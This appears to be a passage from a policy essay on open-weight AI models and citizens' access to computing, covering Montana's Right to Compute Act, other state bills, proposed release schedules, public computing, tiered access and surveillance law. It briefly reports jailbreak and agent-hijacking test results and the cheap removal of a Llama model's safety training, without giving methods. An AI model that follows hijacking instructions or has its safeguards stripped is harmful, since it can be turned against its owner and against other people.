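On 16 April 2025, Montana's governor signed the first American law protecting a right to compute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Its definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. The definition does not mention model weights, but it seems to cover a model on a home computer.

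The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws that burden basic rights. Suppose a Montana county banned large graphics cards from homes because they might overload the wiring. Fire safety may well be a compelling interest, but the county could protect it by limiting how much power a house draws, so the ban would probably fail.

The act lists some interests that count as compelling:

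- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with fraud and deception;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes;
- preventing nuisances caused by data centres.

The list is not exhaustive. After an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, a court might well accept that requiring a licence for powerful home computers is necessary to protect the public. The protection could therefore fail in an emergency, when a government would be most eager to search for models.

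The main clause is also ambiguous. It covers restrictions "which infringe" on the rights to property and free expression, so an owner might first have to prove that a rule infringes one of those rights. But the legislature's findings apply the test to any restriction on lawful private use.

The act binds only Montana's state and local governments and does not override federal law, so it would not have affected the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. It also does not require a company to keep serving anyone. Unlike the Second Amendment, which gun owners can invoke against both Congress and the states, the act is an ordinary statute that a later legislature could repeal.

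Supporters sometimes describe the act inaccurately. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says it requires a shutdown mechanism for AI systems and an annual risk review, but the enacted law requires neither. Lawmakers replaced the shutdown requirement with a duty to write a risk management policy after deploying an AI system that controls critical infrastructure.

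Bills in other states have made slow progress. Ohio's bill would protect developing and possessing computational resources as well as using them. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 392*. The committee's text, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, would restrain state agencies and local governments but exempts the General Assembly, so it would not stop legislators from banning open weights.

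New Hampshire's bill did not become law; legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). A separate proposal would put the right to compute in the state's constitution, which would bind future legislatures and come closer to the Second Amendment. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) also lists bills in South Carolina and Virginia. Right-to-compute laws remain a small part of state policy. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws that states had enacted that year by 1 July.

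The bills appear to follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts legislation for states. ALEC presents the right as an extension of property rights. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) compares such laws to protections for free speech and the press, because they make government intervention hard to justify.

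Critics see right-to-compute laws as a favour to technology companies. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which tracks state laws that override local ones, told Route Fifty that companies want to build data centres and sell AI without limits from local governments. She argues that a right to compute does not apply where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate, such as protecting older people from scams.

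Supporters could reply that Montana's act leaves room for rules against fraud, but the critics are right about who benefits, because companies are private owners too. A firm with 100,000 chips can invoke the act as easily as a student with one graphics card, and the firm can afford better lawyers. The act would still protect the student from an overzealous county, but it wouldn't give her a model or reduce the firm's advantage over her.

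### Supply: a trade with the frontier labs

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed a way to make American developers publish models regularly. The leading labs want to cooperate against theft and distillation, for instance by sharing information about suspicious accounts. Regulators may treat agreements among rivals as collusion, so the labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect specified kinds of cooperation from liability.

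Under the think tank's proposal, any lab that used the safe harbour would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had judged each one safe enough to publish. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular. Any company with servers could host the models, so competition should push the price of using them towards the cost of the computing.

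The institute's main aim is to win users back from China. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese labs handled more than 45 percent of the weekly volume by April 2026. The institute considers this a security risk. It cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also 12 times as likely to follow an outsider's hostile instructions.

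The hijacking result matters more than the jailbreaking result to someone who wants a model for protection, because a hijacked agent can be used against its owner, while a model that is easy to jailbreak endangers other people. Openness does not seem to cause the vulnerability to hijacking, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted it at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the test.

The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be suitable for release, because they must beat the Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not threaten the labs' intellectual property. By Epoch AI's main estimate, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, so an American release would have to trail by less than that to beat them. Labs may be unwilling to give away models that new.

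The release schedule also matters. If a lab released a model once a year, and each release was three months behind the frontier, people who relied on that lab would be 15 months behind just before the next release. Quarterly releases would keep them between three and six months behind. A lab that disliked either schedule could give up the safe harbour.

The safe harbour also creates a risk for citizens. Closed labs can check one another partly because a customer rejected by one can go to the next. If they share lists of suspicious accounts, a person whom one lab wrongly bans might lose access to every lab. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting what the labs may share and giving people a way to appeal.

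The plan is only a proposal, but its scheduled releases would make citizens, who cannot train these models themselves, less dependent on China's export rules. The releases would matter even more if the US government went ahead with the measures it has considered against Chinese models. However, the labs would keep their newest models, and the government could have access to those too.

### Production: public computers and shared models

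Public computing programmes try to let people outside the large companies train their own models. Garrido-Merchán gives two examples, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States and Europe's EuroHPC, which both pool publicly funded computers for many users. The July letter on open weights also included a request for more computing power for researchers.

The sums are small by the industry's standards. In January 2023 the task force that planned NAIRR asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, which is $2.6 billion about every 31 hours. Not all of that spending is for training AI, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the task force's request.

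BLOOM, an open model that the BigScience research collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer, is an example of what such a programme can produce. The 2022 model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 170 times as many.

A public computer also has to serve many people. GPT-5's final training run would have needed roughly 21,000 chips for three months, based on the assumptions used earlier to estimate its cost. A public centre with 10,000 such chips would have to turn away all other users for more than six months to repeat that run. It would do more good by supporting many smaller projects, such as building models for neglected languages or testing other developers' models.

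A government that pays for the computers can also decide who uses them. It might fund a university studying crop disease and reject one studying police surveillance. Garrido-Merchán favours shared rule-making, which could reduce this risk. Shared rule-making distinguishes a commons from a company, whose owners decide, and from a regulator, which follows a statute. An open download also differs from a commons, because anyone may take the file and nobody has to contribute to the next one.

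Communities may find data easier to govern together than frontier chips. In a data cooperative, members jointly own and manage their information, much as credit union members own the business that holds their savings. Federated learning lets several groups train a shared model while each keeps its own records. Tenants' unions in ten cities could use it to build a model that detects illegal rent increases, without sending any tenant's lease to a central computer. The model would not be close to the frontier, but it would be useful, and it would draw on information that neither a large landlord nor a frontier lab could easily collect.

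### Danger: testing models or sorting users

Dario Amodei wants mandatory testing in which evaluators would measure a model's dangerous abilities before release. Anyone could download an open model that passed. The rule would restrict particular models regardless of who uses them.

Testing an open model is harder than testing a hosted one because evaluators also have to consider what others could turn it into. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing. Testing the original model would have revealed little about the altered one. Evaluators therefore need to retrain a model for harmful purposes themselves and see how dangerous it becomes.

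Z.ai, which makes the open GLM models, has accepted part of this reasoning. The safety organisation Concordia AI worked with it to write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which recommends stricter limits for open weights than for hosted models because developers lose control of the weights once they release them. The framework also lists spreading power beyond a few countries and labs as a benefit of openness. It is voluntary, and Z.ai has an interest in keeping open releases acceptable, but it is evidence that a company can support both openness and testing.

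Tiered release allows several degrees of openness instead of a single pass or fail. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would base the degree on how well a developer has shown that a model is safe. They object that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Under their plan, a very capable model could still be open if its developer had credible evidence that the risks were under control.

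Toh and Jain would go much further and have regulators decide who may use each class of model. Anyone could use models for learning, even anonymously, but those models' abilities would be deliberately limited. Users of more capable models for research and business would increasingly have to register and accept monitoring. Only approved organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download them. Each model would be placed in the highest class that it reaches on any one measure, so an agent that can act alone for long periods might count as frontier even if its test scores were ordinary.

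This might prevent some attacks, but the rifle comparison would no longer hold, because the law would limit citizens to weaker models, while Toh and Jain list defence among the uses of the frontier class. A journalist who needed a fairly strong model to read leaked files might have to give her name and let somebody record her use. Mandatory testing weakens citizens' position less, because a frontier model that passes remains available to them.

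Either system gives power to whoever runs the tests. Officials could delay a model because it is good at finding corruption but claim the reason was cybersecurity. Public criteria, independent evaluators and a right to appeal would make this harder.

### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open licence from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b are each at roughly half this threshold, while GPT-5 is well above it. Toh and Jain point out that compute becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it.

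A voluntary code helps developers comply with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that open models are difficult to monitor after release, and puts more weight on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand.

The American position is less clear. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The White House has not published its August framework for testing new models, so outsiders cannot confirm whether it exempts Chinese open models. Even if the framework covers them, it may have little effect, because Chinese developers have little reason to comply with a voluntary American request to hand over models before release.

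Congress has considered binding rules. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Law360) reports that a bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from regulating model development for three years. *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that important members of both parties strongly criticised a recent House draft. Senate negotiators plan to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and Montana's act could not protect anyone from the federal power to block models.

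### Power that answers to several authorities

Spreading access may not be the only way to keep powerful institutions in check. Alex Chalmers argues in an essay for the Cosmos Institute that people can be free even where some institutions are very powerful, as long as those institutions are "answerable to more than one authority at a time" and people have organisations of their own through which to resist them. Belshaw quotes the essay in *The concentration of power in AI labs*.

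Chalmers would leave most decisions about how to use AI to the people who know the work, through professional bodies, universities and open-source communities. A medical association could refuse to approve any model that sent patients' records to its developer, and a company that wanted to sell to doctors would have to comply. States would handle a few larger problems, such as securing frontier weights and limiting dangerous abilities.

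Chalmers accepts that a handful of companies will control the strongest models. He thinks models built by communities would never match the labs' abilities, so he doesn't share the hope that they could replace the labs. He wants the companies to have to satisfy many institutions, because a company that answers to only one regulator may be able to capture it.

The argument is mainly about companies and is harder to apply to governments. A medical association can stop doctors from buying a model, but it cannot stop the police from using one. It would also lose influence if hospitals no longer needed many doctors, because doctors' refusal to use a product would then matter less, just as a strike would. A government that means to rule alone can take over the institutions that oppose it, but it would have to take over or defeat each one, which takes time and is hard to hide.

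Surveillance law can limit a state more directly by reducing the information it can get. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) describes a law that lets people demand that businesses delete information obtained from third parties, with some exceptions. Once a business deletes a record, an agency cannot buy it from that business. But people have to request the deletion, and the law does not cover tax or Medicaid records, which the government holds itself.

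Another of the new laws allows only California's attorney general to sue private companies under the state's privacy act over one type of claim about tracking on websites and apps. Governor Gavin Newsom said people were using such lawsuits to extract money from small businesses. He may be right, but the law also leaves one elected official to decide whether to bring cases that thousands of people could once bring themselves.

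Courts and auditors also need evidence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws may help outsiders check on developers, but an auditor checking on an immigration agency would need the agency's own records, including which databases it searched, who approved each search and how often it visited the wrong address.

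### More capability for citizens, or less for others

| Measure | Does it give citizens capability? | Does it limit those who have more? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to compute | It protects what they already have | It limits state and local governments but also protects large companies | Law in Montana, with little progress elsewhere |
| Safe harbour for open releases | Yes, below the frontier | No, it lets the leading labs cooperate more | Proposal |
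| Public computing | Yes, for those who get time on the machines | No | Operating on a small scale |
| Mandatory testing | No, though it leaves them the models that pass | It limits developers' releases | Drafts in Congress |
| Access by class of user | Only up to a ceiling | It limits private users much more than the state | Proposal |
| Surveillance law, courts and audits | No | Yes, where officials obey | Uneven |

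Limits on face searches, or on arrests without good evidence, might have helped the woman whom officers pulled from a van in Oregon, even if she had never heard of open weights. A cheaper model or time on a public computer would not have helped her. The journalist with leaked files, however, needs a model that nobody else can monitor, and a right to own one is useful to her if she can also get a good one.

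Open weights can also help the institutions that limit the state. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can examine an open model for biases and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. If a police force used Llama to pick out threatening messages, a university could download the same version and measure how often it misread jokes in Spanish as threats. A defence lawyer could then present the results in court. The university could run this test without a better model than the police have, but it would need a judge's help to find out whether the police had altered their copy.
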